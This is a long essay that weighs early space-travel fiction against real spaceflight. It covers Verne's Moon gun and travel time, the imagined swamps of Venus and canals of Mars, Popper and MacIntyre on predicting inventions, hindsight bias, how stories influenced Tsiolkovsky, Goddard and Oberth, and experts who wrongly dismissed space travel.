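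China aims to land people on the Moon before 2030. *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes a plan in which one rocket sends a lander to lunar orbit and a second sends three astronauts to meet it. Two of them then go down to the surface. In late November the Long March-10 Moon rocket had not yet made its verification flight, and the lander had not flown, according to Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026). The Chinese engineers are as unlike the Gun Club as NASA's were. Wang Xiang, a deputy chief designer of the programme, says in David's *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030* (2026) that they try to fly every crewed mission without a crew first.

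Rivalry is again part of the motive. The Jerusalem Post links NASA's new plan to delays and to competition from China, and NASA lists "maintaining U.S. superiority in exploration and discovery" as a goal. But NASA now receives less than half of one per cent of federal spending, about a tenth of its share in 1966, during Apollo. Even so, Artemis had cost about $93 billion by 2025.

Private companies have come closer to the old stories than anyone could have said in 1972. Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that on the next flight, in November, the launch tower caught the spacecraft in its mechanical arms, though the booster came down in the sea. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket, by contrast, blew up on the launch pad during a test in May, and Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn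 flights by year’s end* (2026) describes the wreckage.

Heinlein may have been right but early. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Jeff Bezos of Blue Origin have something of Harriman's wealth and ambition, and their companies own the vehicles they build, as his did. Jared Isaacman, a billionaire who paid for two private flights into Earth orbit and commanded both, now runs NASA. A long pause in exploration also has a precedent. After the expeditions of Roald Amundsen and Robert Scott in 1911 and 1912, nobody stood at the South Pole again until an American aircraft landed there in 1956, but people have lived there ever since.

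The funding is evidence against Heinlein, though. NASA awarded SpaceX $2.9 billion for its lander in 2021 and Blue Origin $3.4 billion in 2023. Both companies are also spending their own money, but the customer for the landing is a government. SpaceX's largest private business is internet service for people on Earth, and Starship's first two orbital flights carried satellites for it. All 28 people who have flown to the Moon went on NASA missions. The Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa booked a private trip around it in 2018, but cancelled in 2024 because Starship wasn't ready. Even the South Pole is a doubtful comparison for anyone hoping for Harriman's kind of future, since its residents work at a research station that the United States government funds.

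The writers were early about who would own the ships, and so far they have been wrong about who would pay for the voyage. A prediction without a deadline can never be proved wrong, but Heinlein set a date for his privately financed landing, and it is already forty-eight years late.

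## What people at the time could have known

The excuse that nobody can see far into the future, which people often make for both Verne and Heinlein, works much better for some errors than for others. Heinlein could not have looked up in 1950 who would pay for the first Moon landing, whereas the law of acceleration was already available to Verne in 1865.

Early space-travel fiction contains four kinds of error. Writers set aside limits that scientists already knew, guessed at facts that nobody had observed, left out inventions that did not yet exist, and took for granted choices that people had not yet made. We can judge each error by asking what evidence available when the story was written would have corrected it.

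| Kind of error | Example | Evidence that would have corrected it | Did it exist at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit set aside | Verne's cannon, 1865 | A textbook calculation | Yes, since 1638 |
| Fact not yet observed | Swamps on Venus, 1910s and 1920s | A measurement of the planet's heat | No, not until the 1950s |
| Invention not yet made | Repair crews on Clarke's relay stations, 1945 | A working substitute for the vacuum tube, or proof that one was possible | No, the transistor came two years later |
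| Choice not yet taken | Moon flights that continue after the first landing, 1950s | A sign that somebody would keep paying | Only in part |

### Venus under its clouds

Thick cloud covers all of Venus, so the planet looks like a bright, nearly blank disc through a telescope. Unable to see the surface, writers supposed that it was wet, because clouds on Earth are made of water, and warm, because Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. An early theory of the solar system also held that the outer planets formed first, which would make Venus younger than Earth and perhaps still covered in forests like those that formed Earth's coal.

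The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius popularised this picture in *The Destinies of the Stars* (1918). He described Venus as a swampy planet with an average temperature of about 47 °C. He thought that because the climate never varied, life there had never needed to advance beyond simple forms. Novelists kept the swamps and added dinosaurs. Others preferred a planet-wide ocean, arguing that continents would stir up air currents and break the cloud cover, and a few chose a dusty desert. Readers could have seen from these incompatible versions that the writers were guessing.

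A mild Venus was still a reasonable guess. The planet receives about 1.9 times as much sunlight as the Earth, but its clouds reflect roughly three-quarters of it, while the Earth reflects about 30 per cent. If the sunlight reaching the Earth counts as 1, the two planets absorb

$$\text{Venus: } 1.9 \times 0.25 \approx 0.48 \qquad \text{Earth: } 1 \times 0.7 = 0.7$$

Venus therefore absorbs only about two-thirds as much heat per square metre as Earth does. The calculation leaves out how well the atmosphere holds that heat, and nobody in 1918 knew what the atmosphere of Venus was made of.

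Astronomers in California detected carbon dioxide in the atmosphere of Venus in 1932. By 1940 Rupert Wildt had worked out that the gas could trap enough heat to make the surface hotter than boiling water. In 1956 a radio telescope in Washington picked up microwaves from Venus as strong as those from a body at about 300 °C. The microwaves might have come from electrified gas high above a cool surface, so they did not quite rule out the swamps described in fiction.

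Mariner 2 scanned Venus from close by in December 1962 and settled whether the planet's microwaves came from the ground or from a high layer of gas. The edge of the disc was dimmer than the middle, as expected if the microwaves came from the ground, because those from the edge cross more of the cooler air above. A high layer of gas would have made the edge brighter, because a line of sight there passes through more of the layer. The surface turned out to be hotter than 400 °C. Soviet probes later entered the atmosphere, and in 1970 Venera 7 sent back a temperature from the ground.

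Writers responded much faster to the spacecraft than to Wildt. Heinlein was still writing about Venusian swamps in 1948. Clarke's "Before Eden" (1961) has a hot, dry planet, though with poles cool enough for life. In a 1963 German novel by K. H. Scheer, the hero is surprised to find no jungle, and Larry Niven's "Becalmed in Hell" (1965) is set on the hot Venus that the spacecraft had found. Roger Zelazny set a fishing story on an ocean-covered Venus that same year, but as deliberate nostalgia. In 1968 Brian Aldiss and Harry Harrison collected older stories and articles in the anthology *Farewell, Fantastic Venus*. After that, most writers lost interest in the planet.

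A novelist writing in 1918 could not have known that Venus had no swamps, but could have admitted to guessing. By 1950, novelists could have consulted a published calculation, but most ignored it.

### The canals of Mars

Mars has thin air and few clouds, so astronomers could see its surface, but not clearly. In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported a network of fine lines and called them *canali*, which means "channels". English speakers read it as "canals", which implied that someone had built them. In three books published between 1895 and 1908, the American astronomer Percival Lowell argued that an ancient Martian people had dug them to irrigate a drying planet with water from its poles. This fit the theory that Venus was a young planet and Mars an old one.

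Canals appeared in fiction as early as 1883, and Lowell's dying civilisation lasted in stories for decades. But unlike with Venus, good evidence against the idea came early. In 1903 Edward Maunder, an astronomer at Greenwich, had schoolboys copy a picture of a planet that had blotches and dots but no straight lines. Many of the boys who sat too far away to see the details drew canals. In 1907 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace argued in a book that Mars was far too cold for Lowell's scheme and that water in open canals would evaporate on the way. Two years later Eugène Antoniadi used a very large telescope near Paris and saw irregular patches where others had drawn lines.

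How much a writer could have known about the canals depends on the date. Lasswitz was following the astronomy of his day when he gave Mars an advanced society in 1897. By 1912, when Edgar Rice Burroughs began his Martian adventures, a careful reader had reason to doubt the canals, and by 1949, when Heinlein used them in *Red Planet*, those reasons were forty years old. Some later writers knew this. C. S. Lewis put canals in his 1938 novel and told a scientific critic that he did not believe in them but they belonged to the popular tradition. Under the rule for reading these stories, his canals are scenery and don't count as a prediction.

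Mariner 4 photographed only about one per cent of the Martian surface in July 1965, but its measurement of air pressure did as much as the pictures to discredit the older idea of Mars. As the craft passed behind the planet, its radio signal travelled through the Martian air, which bent it. From the amount of bending, scientists calculated that the pressure at the ground was between 4 and 7 millibars, under one per cent of the Earth's. Water boils at about its freezing point at that pressure, so an open canal could not stay full.

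Engineers also got the surface pressure on Mars wrong. Many astronomers of the 1950s believed it was about 85 millibars, and von Braun's Mars plan of that decade relied on that figure to land crews in giant winged gliders. The air is actually roughly fourteen times thinner, so the same wings would have to move nearly four times as fast to hold the glider up. The astronomer Carl Sagan pointed out in 1978 that writers had taken their swamps and canals from planetary scientists, who had made the mistakes first.

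Writers began to fill Mars with human settlers instead of Martians, although some, like Ray Bradbury in *The Martian Chronicles* (1950), had kept the older picture of Mars for its mood after it was no longer scientifically credible.

### Popper, MacIntyre and the wheel

Missing inventions raise a harder problem than missing measurements, because some philosophers have argued that nobody could foresee them even in principle. Karl Popper made the case in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end, which he associated with Hegel and Marx. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, reproduces the argument, which runs as follows:

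1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of history can serve as a basis for predicting it.
5. Therefore historicism has set itself an impossible aim.

Popper's argument depends almost entirely on its second step, which he justifies by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire explains that if we could predict a piece of future knowledge, we would already have it. Popper admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had one in *The Open Universe*, which he did not publish until 1982. That proof was meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

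Even if the second step is sound, the third is too broad. New knowledge influences some parts of history more than others, and a forecaster who can't predict discoveries can still predict the parts that don't depend on them. Popper himself wrote that the argument rules out predicting developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them, and that economists, for example, could still predict what would happen under stated conditions.

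Predicting an invention in full means inventing it. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates this in *After Virtue* (1981) by retelling an example of Popper's. Somebody in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just done so.

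MacIntyre limits this to radically new concepts. A flying machine isn't one, because anybody familiar with birds and machines can combine the two ideas. He uses Verne as his example, and says Verne foretold aeroplanes and submarines only in the sense that people credit Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess, with foretelling aeroplanes, since neither had rational grounds for the prediction.

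But the history of the wheel also suggests a reply to him. According to Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, the rolling cylinder was easy to think of, but joining it to a platform that stays still was hard, and nobody managed it until about 3500 BC. Someone who had dragged a stone over logs, carrying each log round to the front as it came out at the back, could well have wished for rollers that travelled with the load. That person need not have thought of an axle to predict that somebody would find a way to do this, because a prediction can specify what an invention will do without specifying its design.

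Much of invention also consists of combining existing things. In *Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology*, Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested how often a simple statistical model could anticipate new combinations in American patents. They used 438 classes of technology, which form 95,703 possible pairs. The model rates a pair as likely to be combined if both classes are common and tend to appear alongside similar sets of other classes. By 2015 inventors had combined 63,696 of the pairs, and the model had rated 53,533 of these (84 per cent) as likely at some point beforehand. It rated 16,723 as unlikely in the year before inventors combined them, including 9,131 that it had earlier rated as likely.

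The 84 per cent figure overstates the model's accuracy, because two-thirds of all possible pairs eventually connected and about 20,000 flagged pairs were still unconnected at any given time. On those figures, roughly 73 per cent of the pairs it ever flagged had connected by 2015, compared with 67 per cent of all pairs. The model also can't predict an entirely new class of technology, which is the case MacIntyre cares about.

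Inventions are harder to predict the further ahead they are. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) points out that each new technology can become a component of later ones. Next year's inventions will use parts that exist today, but the following year's will also use parts invented in between. Someone writing in 1903 about a voyage in the 1960s would have had to predict inventions whose components had not yet been invented.

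### Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's paper of 1903

Proving from known laws that a means would work if somebody could build it is a stronger form of foresight than naming a function. Popper's philosophy allows for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he took the typical scientific prediction to be conditional, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because they also know that the conditions for it hold, since the solar system repeats its motions and almost nothing disturbs it. Human society isn't like that, so he saw no hope of predicting a revolution in the same way.

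Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation is a conditional prediction. Given a rocket's exhaust speed and the share of its weight that is fuel, anyone can calculate the speed it will reach. Tsiolkovsky had suggested jet propulsion for spaceships in 1883, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Tsiolkovsky, Konstantin*, and he wrote science fiction as well as theory. *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (Tsiolkovskiy, 1903) starts with the heights that balloons can reach, then makes the case for a rocket that burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen.

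He put the exhaust speed at 5.7 kilometres a second, which assumes that nearly all the energy of the burning fuel goes into motion. Real engines manage about 4.4. His figure gives a mass ratio for escaping the Earth of

$$e^{11.2/5.7} \approx 7$$

where the true one, before gravity and air take their share, is nearly 13. An error of that size would have embarrassed an engine designer, but it does not upset the conclusion, because 13 is also within reach.

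At a ratio of 13, everything except fuel, including tanks, engines and crew, has to fit into less than 8 per cent of the starting weight. The practical way to manage this is to build the rocket in stages and drop each one when it is empty. The Encyclopedia credits Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper with this idea too, but that is doubtful, since "Cosmic Rocket Trains", where he worked out his multistage schemes, is dated 1929 in his *Selected Works* (2006). In 1903 he also had no pumps that could move such cold liquids fast enough and no way to keep the engine from melting. He had shown that the rocket was possible without being able to say how to build it, which the argument about the wheel seems to rule out.

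Five years later Dominik sent his hero to Mars by anti-gravity, and the Captain Mors booklets began with their giant magnet. The writers could have known better, because the relevant science was already available. Newton's laws were more than two centuries old, and William Moore, a British mathematician, had published the theory of rocket motion in 1813. Chemists knew how to liquefy hydrogen and how much heat it gives off when it burns.

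The finished argument was much harder to find. Tsiolkovsky wrote the paper in 1898, but it was not published until May 1903, when it appeared in the Russian magazine *Science Review*, whose editor died the following month. EBSCO's *Tsiolkovsky Proposes Using Liquid Oxygen for Space Travel* attributes the delay partly to how technical the paper was. According to History of Information's *Tsiolkovsky Begins Modern Spaceflight Theory*, a second part followed in a Russian aeronautical journal in 1911 and 1912, and Tsiolkovsky issued a third himself as a pamphlet in 1914. EBSCO reports that there was little reaction, whereas Goddard's paper on rockets caused a furor after it was published in the United States in 1919. The 1903 paper was not translated until much later, and an editor's note to the English version concludes that the paper had hardly any effect on rocket research in other countries.

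A German engineer who did come across Tsiolkovsky's work would have found a provincial schoolteacher with no university degree and no experiments, whose proposal was much like the one Ganswindt had made in Berlin. Dominik therefore has a fair excuse for overlooking the rocket, but a weaker one for anti-gravity, because the objection based on conservation of energy was in any physics textbook.

"Available at the date of writing" can therefore mean that someone could work out the right answer, or that other people had access to it and good reason to believe it. By 1903 one man had worked it out, but very few people could have read his answer, and fewer had a good reason to believe it.

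Readers could not have learned from the paper whether anyone would choose to build such a rocket. MacIntyre argues that people who haven't made up their minds cannot predict their own decisions. Outside observers can't fully predict those decisions either, he says, because they don't yet know what they themselves will do to influence the outcome. This is too strong as a general rule, since insurers predict the behaviour of large groups every day. It holds better for a single decision by a few people, like the one that ended the Moon landings after 1972. No evidence from 1950 could have revealed that decision, but a writer at the time could have noticed that the Moon offered almost nothing to sell, and so treated a second decade of flights as doubtful.

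### Why the right answer looks obvious now

Anyone who judges these writers today knows how space travel turned out, and that knowledge makes the outcome seem easier to foresee than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, called hindsight bias, in 1975 with accounts of little-known events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some readers how the war had ended, giving different groups different endings, and asked them to judge the possible outcomes as if they didn't know. They still rated the ending they had been given as more likely than other readers did.

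In *The Black Swan*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb makes the same tendency part of his definition of a "black swan", a rare event of great consequence that people explain afterwards as if it had been predictable. In a passage reprinted in MacTutor's *Prologue to The Black Swan*, he suggests listing the inventions and great changes of your own lifetime and asking how many arrived on schedule. This exercise relies on remembering what people expected, and those memories change once people know the outcome. Old novels and papers are better evidence because their dates and wording stay fixed.

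In 1903, a reader would have found only scattered proposals, most of them bad. The path from Tsiolkovsky to Goddard to the Saturn V seems obvious only in hindsight, and even Goddard redid much of Tsiolkovsky's work without his help. A reader who trusted Tsiolkovsky's judgement in general would also have backed the all-metal airship that he spent years promoting, which never flew.

One safeguard is to look for objections that people made at the time. These objections still have to be judged carefully, because Gostkowski was as confident in 1900 that a rocket could not work in space as Wallace was in 1907 that Mars had no canal-builders. Readers could have checked both claims against known physics, and only Wallace's would have passed. By contrast, nobody in 1903 could have checked whether engineers would one day learn to handle liquid hydrogen.

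## What the stories got right: reasoning, coincidence and influence

Hindsight can make a story look better or worse than it deserves. On the way home from the Moon in July 1969, Neil Armstrong reminded television viewers that Verne had described such a voyage a century earlier. He said Verne's spaceship, *Columbia*, had left from Florida and landed in the Pacific. *How Jules Verne predicted the Artemis 2 mission to the moon* (2026) quotes the broadcast. (Armstrong had the name slightly wrong, since the Columbiad is Verne's gun and the shell has no name.) Futility Closet's *Over the Moon* (2008) adds that both craft carried three people, were mostly aluminium and had similar sizes and weights.

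A match between a story and later events is good evidence of foresight only if the writer reached it by reasoning from facts that also constrained the real engineers. Matches can also arise by coincidence, because a book with hundreds of details will get some right, or by influence, because the story helped to bring the event about.

### Verne's voyage against the record

| Claimed match | Verne's two novels | What happened | Best explanation |
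|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 27°7′ north, near Tampa | About 28½° north, on the Atlantic coast | Mostly reasoning |
| Crew of three | Three men | Three on each Apollo flight, four on Artemis II | Coincidence |
| Aluminium | Aluminium walls a foot thick | Aluminium cabin inside a steel shell and heat shield | Reasoning |
| Time to the Moon | 97 hours | 69 hours for Apollo 8, 76 for Apollo 11 | Reasoning |
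| Pacific landing | Accidental, off Mexico | Planned, mostly in mid-ocean | Coincidence |
| Weight | 19,250 pounds | Under 11,000 pounds returned on Apollo 8 | No match |
| Cost | $5.4 million | $25.4 billion for the programme | No match |

Verne did reason his way to Florida. His gun fires straight up, so the Moon has to pass directly overhead. The Moon never strays further from the equator than the tilt of the Earth's axis plus the tilt of its own orbit:

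$$23.4^\circ + 5.1^\circ = 28.5^\circ$$

Verne's observatory therefore tells the Gun Club to stay within 28 degrees of the equator. The club insists on American soil, which leaves only southern Florida and southern Texas. Barbicane picks Florida because it has only one eligible town, whereas the eleven in Texas would keep quarrelling over which of them should get the gun.

*How Jules Verne predicted the Artemis 2 mission to the moon* credits him with a different reason, the extra speed that a rocket gets from the Earth's rotation. The ground in Florida moves east at about 409 metres a second, and a rocket that heads east keeps all of it. A shell fired straight up gains almost nothing, because the two speeds are at right angles:

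$$\sqrt{10{,}970^2 + 409^2} \approx 10{,}978 \text{ metres per second}$$

That is an increase of less than 8 metres a second. Verne's astronomers mention the rotation only as a cause of sideways drift that the gunners must allow for.

A rocket doesn't need the Moon overhead, and the Soviet Union launched its Moon probes from 46 degrees north. Verne therefore chose a good site for a reason that applies only to guns. David Darling says that Verne's project and Apollo both required a latitude below 28 degrees, but his figures put the Apollo pad at 28°27′. NASA also wanted a site on American soil with open sea to the east, where spent stages could fall, and few places meet all those conditions.

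The contest with Texas is a weaker match. Futility Closet compares it with the choice of Houston for Mission Control, but that contest was for a control centre, and NASA decided it in 1961. A closer coincidence is that NASA's survey team first favoured an air base in Tampa, and Houston moved up when the Air Force decided to keep the base.

Verne's travel time is probably his best result. Johannes Kepler had found by 1619 that the square of an orbit's period grows with the cube of its average radius. The Moon takes 27.3 days to go round the Earth. A shell with barely enough speed to reach it follows half of a very thin ellipse, whose average radius is half the Moon's distance, so the trip takes

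$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 27.3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{3/2} \approx 4.8 \text{ days}$$

The club fires when the Moon is at its closest, about 8 per cent nearer than average. This cuts the travel time to about 102 hours, and the Moon's pull speeds up the last stretch. Verne's 97 hours is therefore about right for an unpowered shell.

Apollo was faster because its rockets gave it slightly more speed than the trip required. Invention & Technology compares Verne's figure with Apollo 11's time from lift-off to landing, which it gives as 100 hours 46 minutes (the actual time was nearly 103 hours). But that includes more than two hours orbiting the Earth and about a day orbiting the Moon. The magazine gives 72 hours 51 minutes for the crossing between the two orbits.

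Verne also deserves credit for choosing aluminium. His gunners pick it because an iron shell of the same size would be too heavy, at 67,440 pounds. Aluminium was so costly in 1865 that one committee member protests at the price of nine dollars a pound, and according to Invention & Technology the actual price did not fall that low for another two decades. Aircraft builders and Apollo's engineers later chose aluminium for its lightness too, but the Apollo capsule also had a steel outer shell and a heat shield because bare aluminium would have melted during re-entry.

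### Inflated matches and lucky ones

The match between Verne's cost and Apollo 8's comes from a bad conversion. David Darling converts Verne's $5,446,675 to $12.1 billion in 1969 and compares it with $14.4 billion for Apollo 8. That conversion would require prices to have risen about 2,200-fold, but they had risen about two and a half times. His figure for Apollo 8 is more than half the cost of the whole Apollo programme.

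The most striking claim is about the landing. A passage in TYWKIWDBI's *The Apollo program and Jules Verne* (2010), from the introduction to another Verne novel, quotes a letter from the astronaut Frank Borman to Verne's grandson. Borman writes that his craft had the same weight and height as Verne's and came down "a mere two and a half miles" from the point in the novel. (The passage names Apollo 9, which never left Earth orbit. Borman commanded Apollo 8.)

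Only the heights are close, at about twelve feet for the shell and eleven for the capsule. Verne's shell lands at 27°7′ north and about 118°40′ west. NASA's mission report puts Apollo 8 at 8°8′ north and 165°2′ west, some 5,300 kilometres away. According to NASA, the capsule landed within 5,000 yards, or about two and a half nautical miles, of its recovery ship, the USS *Yorktown*. Somebody may have confused the distance to the ship with the distance to Verne's landing point.

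A Pacific landing is a weak match because that ocean covers about a third of the globe. Verne's travellers never planned to come back. Their shell has no parachute and falls beside a Navy ship that happens to be measuring the depth for a telegraph cable.

The crew of three is an accident of the plot. Ardan volunteers first, and then stops Barbicane and Nicholl from fighting a duel by inviting them both along. NASA settled on three astronauts in 1960, before it had decided how to land, while the Soviet plan for a Moon landing used two.

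Anyone looking for coincidences also has ten crewed flights to choose from. Apollo 8 supplies a December launch, as in the novel, and Apollo 11 supplies the name *Columbia*. For the length of the trip, Apollo 12 is best, since it lasted 10 days 4½ hours and Verne's voyage lasts 10 days 2½ hours. Artemis II was about a day shorter, but it came down off San Diego, roughly 600 kilometres from Verne's spot and far closer than any Apollo crew. Suppose a detail has a 5 per cent chance of matching any one flight. If the flights were independent, its chance of matching at least one of the ten would be

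$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Real flights resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but a novel with as many numbers as Verne's would still produce plenty of matches.

Readers also forget the misses. Verne puts his gun on a Florida hill 1,800 feet high, although the state's highest point is 345 feet. His travellers throw a dead dog out of a hatch, working fast to avoid losing much air. Readers forget whole books too. Science News' *Many fictional moon voyages preceded the Apollo landing* shows how many such stories there were, and nobody compares Apollo with Verne's *Hector Servadac* (1877), in which a comet carries off a piece of the Earth and the people on it.

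In RocketSTEM's *Artemis II moonshot reflects a spacefaring vision of Jules Verne’s 1865 novel*, the literature scholar Anastasia Klimchynskaya looks for Verne's foresight in the consequences of the voyage. Tampa grows rich on the project, and then the blast flattens the town and raises a storm that sinks ships. These consequences are better evidence of foresight than the list of gadgets, because anyone could reason that a huge project would bring money and damage to the place that hosts it. They still need the same checking, because some of the plot is satire. For example, the Gun Club briefly considers invading Mexico for a launch site, which is a joke about gunners.

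### What the rocket pioneers read

Influence is the hardest explanation to weigh, though there is good evidence that space-travel stories inspired engineers. Tsiolkovsky, Robert Goddard and Hermann Oberth worked out the theory of space rockets largely independently, and all three named stories they had read.

Tsiolkovsky was the most cautious about Verne's influence. He wrote in 1911, in the second part of his rocket paper, that he couldn't remember exactly what had started him calculating, but that "possibly the first seeds of the idea" came from Verne (quoted in Gizmodo). He also worked on Verne's problem of launching people from a gun, and suggested in 1895 that a horizontal gun several kilometres long might work if the passenger floated in liquid.

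Goddard named Wells and Garrett Serviss, an American astronomy writer, as influences. In early 1898, when Goddard was fifteen, the *Boston Post* ran a version of Wells's *The War of the Worlds* with the Martians landing near Boston. The paper then ran Serviss's *Edison's Conquest of Mars*, in which Thomas Edison leads a fleet of electrically driven ships against the Martians. Goddard later wrote that the stories "gripped my imagination tremendously". On 19 October 1899 he climbed a cherry tree to prune it and began to imagine a machine that could rise to Mars. He marked the date in his diary for the rest of his life. The machine he pictured that day was a whirling weight rather than a rocket. He hoped it would pull itself upwards, but it could not have worked.

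Oberth's debt to Verne was more technical. His mother gave him the Moon novels when he was about eleven, and he read them until he knew them by heart. He checked Verne's figures and found that the speed was about right but that a cannon launch would be deadly, so he turned to rockets as a gentler way to reach the same speed. Gizmodo quotes him as saying, "I always had in mind the rockets designed by Jules Verne," referring to the small rockets Verne had fitted to the shell for steering.

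These men found a destination in the books, and Oberth also found a problem to solve, but the books contained no working design. Wernher von Braun, for example, recalled eagerly reading, as a young man, Lasswitz's *Two Planets*, whose ships run on anti-gravity.

### *Frau im Mond* and the countdown

In 1929 fiction and engineering met in Fritz Lang's film *Woman in the Moon*, or *Frau im Mond*. Lang hired Oberth as scientific adviser, and the rocket on screen drops its stages as they burn out and presses its crew into their bunks, much as Oberth's 1923 book on space rockets had described. The film is therefore poor evidence that film-makers can predict rockets, since an engineer had told them what to show. (The Moon's breathable air was there for the sake of the story.)

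The film counts down the seconds before launch. Lang later explained that an audience doesn't know when an upward count will end, but knows what happens at zero. Verne's engineer had counted up to forty. Rocket crews adopted the backward count, probably with the film in mind. They might have come up with it anyway, because they have to finish many tasks before a fixed moment.

The studio also paid Oberth to build a real rocket for the premiere. He failed, and an explosion injured him. But the effort led to a small liquid-fuel engine that he tested in July 1930 with several helpers, including the eighteen-year-old von Braun. Twelve years later, von Braun's team painted a woman sitting on a crescent moon on the first V-2 to make a fully successful flight.

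### Would anyone have gone without the books?

Arthur C. Clarke was sure that people would not have reached the Moon without Wells, Verne and their successors. The evidence doesn't show this, because nobody can know whether the Moon landings would have happened without the novels.

The fact that the pioneers had read Verne also doesn't prove much, because he was one of the most widely read authors in the world. If nine in ten technically minded boys of the time read him, the share of readers in a group of pioneers who had all read him would be only about 1.1 times the share among other engineers. A proper test would compare the share of Verne readers among rocket engineers with the share among, say, bridge engineers of the same age. Oberth's calculations and Goddard's diary are better evidence, because they connect the reading to particular work.

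Armies also had their own reasons to want long-range rockets, and the rockets that launched the first satellites began as missiles. Someone would probably have built large rockets without Verne. It is much less clear whether a government would then have spent billions on sending people to the Moon, and stories could have influenced that choice most.

Gizmodo calls Verne's forecasts self-fulfilling, meaning that he caused the future more than he foresaw it. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, used the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing. The rumour comes true, but that doesn't show that the person who started it was good at assessing banks. Verne's case is similar, if less extreme. An author shows foresight by picking out things that were going to happen anyway. If a book inspires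 people to work on making its prediction true, the result doesn't show whether the author was skilled or lucky.

The damage is limited, because influence can change what people choose to do but not the laws of nature. Verne's admirers could decide to go to the Moon, but they could not make his cannon work, although several tried. The rocket enthusiast Max Valier concluded in 1924 that it would need a lead-filled tungsten-steel shell and a mountain on the equator, and that it could not carry passengers. Enthusiasm could not alter Kepler's law either, so Verne's figure of 97 hours is still fair evidence of skill.

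### Jean Petithuguenin's international crew

An obscure book can be a cleaner test because it is less likely to have inspired anyone to work on spaceflight. The French writer Jean Petithuguenin published *An International Mission to the Moon* in a magazine in 1926 and as a book in 1933. Kes Lippert reviewed it on the European Space Agency's blog about Orion, the spacecraft that flew Artemis II.

Petithuguenin's crew come from ten countries, including Japan and Brazil, and travel by rocket. They are weightless throughout the voyage, as Verne's travellers should have been. On the Moon they wear spacesuits with radios, and someone always stays on board.

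He also made two mistakes about the launch. The rocket climbs slowly through the atmosphere to avoid overheating, and speeds up only near the vacuum. This wastes fuel, because each second an engine spends holding a ship up against gravity takes 9.8 metres per second off the speed the ship could reach. A 100-kilometre climb at 100 metres a second would take 1,000 seconds and waste 9.8 kilometres a second, almost enough to leave the Earth. The ship also starts under the sea to get a push from buoyancy, which would add little speed. If it were half as dense as water and rose from a depth of 100 metres, it would gain at most 44 metres a second, even without drag.

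In the story, the ship's own gravity holds the crew to the floor. A real thousand-tonne ship would pull on someone five metres from its centre with a force of less than a three-millionth of their normal weight. The officers send orders to the engine room by speaking tube. The travellers think a forest is the best place to land because it would soften the impact.

Lippert also counts solid fuel as a mistake, which is a little harsh. Solid boosters supplied most of Artemis II's thrust at liftoff, although they could not have taken it to the Moon by themselves.

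Petithuguenin chose the rocket by reasoning and cites sources for his technology. He had better sources than Verne or Griffith because Goddard and Oberth had published by then. His international crew is harder to judge as a prediction. In 1969, when all-American crews were flying, it would have looked like a clear mistake. Lippert can count it as a success because the Artemis programme is international and Europe builds part of Orion, although only one of Artemis II's astronauts wasn't American.

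## How writers, scientists and expert panels scored

Petithuguenin was writing fiction, so he never had to say what he thought would really happen. Astronomers, newspaper editors and expert panels made predictions, and they erred in opposite directions. Before the first satellite flew, many called space travel impossible or pointless. Afterwards, many expected people to reach Mars within a few decades.

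### Three denials

Around 1890 the astronomer Max Wilhelm Meyer ran the Urania in Berlin, which had a public observatory and a popular science theatre. The theatre staged a simulated trip to the Moon, but Meyer ruled out people ever travelling to other worlds. No machine of the time could have taken them there, but he had no evidence about machines that hadn't been invented yet.

On 13 January 1920 an editorial in the *New York Times* mocked Robert Goddard, whose paper on high-altitude rockets had suggested sending one to the Moon with a load of flash powder. The editorial writer thought a rocket in a vacuum would have nothing to push against, and wrote that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". Gostkowski, who had less excuse than most, had made the same mistake in Vienna twenty years earlier. The *Times* had even less excuse, because Goddard had fired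 small rocket chambers inside a vacuum tank, measured the recoil and included the results in his paper. The editorial also criticized Verne for letting his travellers use rockets near the Moon, which Verne had got right. The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 took off.

The best-known dismissal of space travel came from Richard Woolley, who told reporters it was "utter bilge" when he arrived in England in January 1956 to become Astronomer Royal. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, twenty-one months later. People usually quote only those two words, but Woolley went on to say that he didn't think anybody would ever put up enough money, and that astronomers would learn more by spending it on telescopes. His forecast was therefore largely about whether anyone would choose to fund space travel. He was right that it would be very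 expensive, but he failed to foresee that two governments would pay for it anyway.

### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Arthur C. Clarke collected statements like these in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and sorted them into two kinds of mistake. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, a vital fact is still undiscovered, and the forecaster doesn't allow for that possibility.

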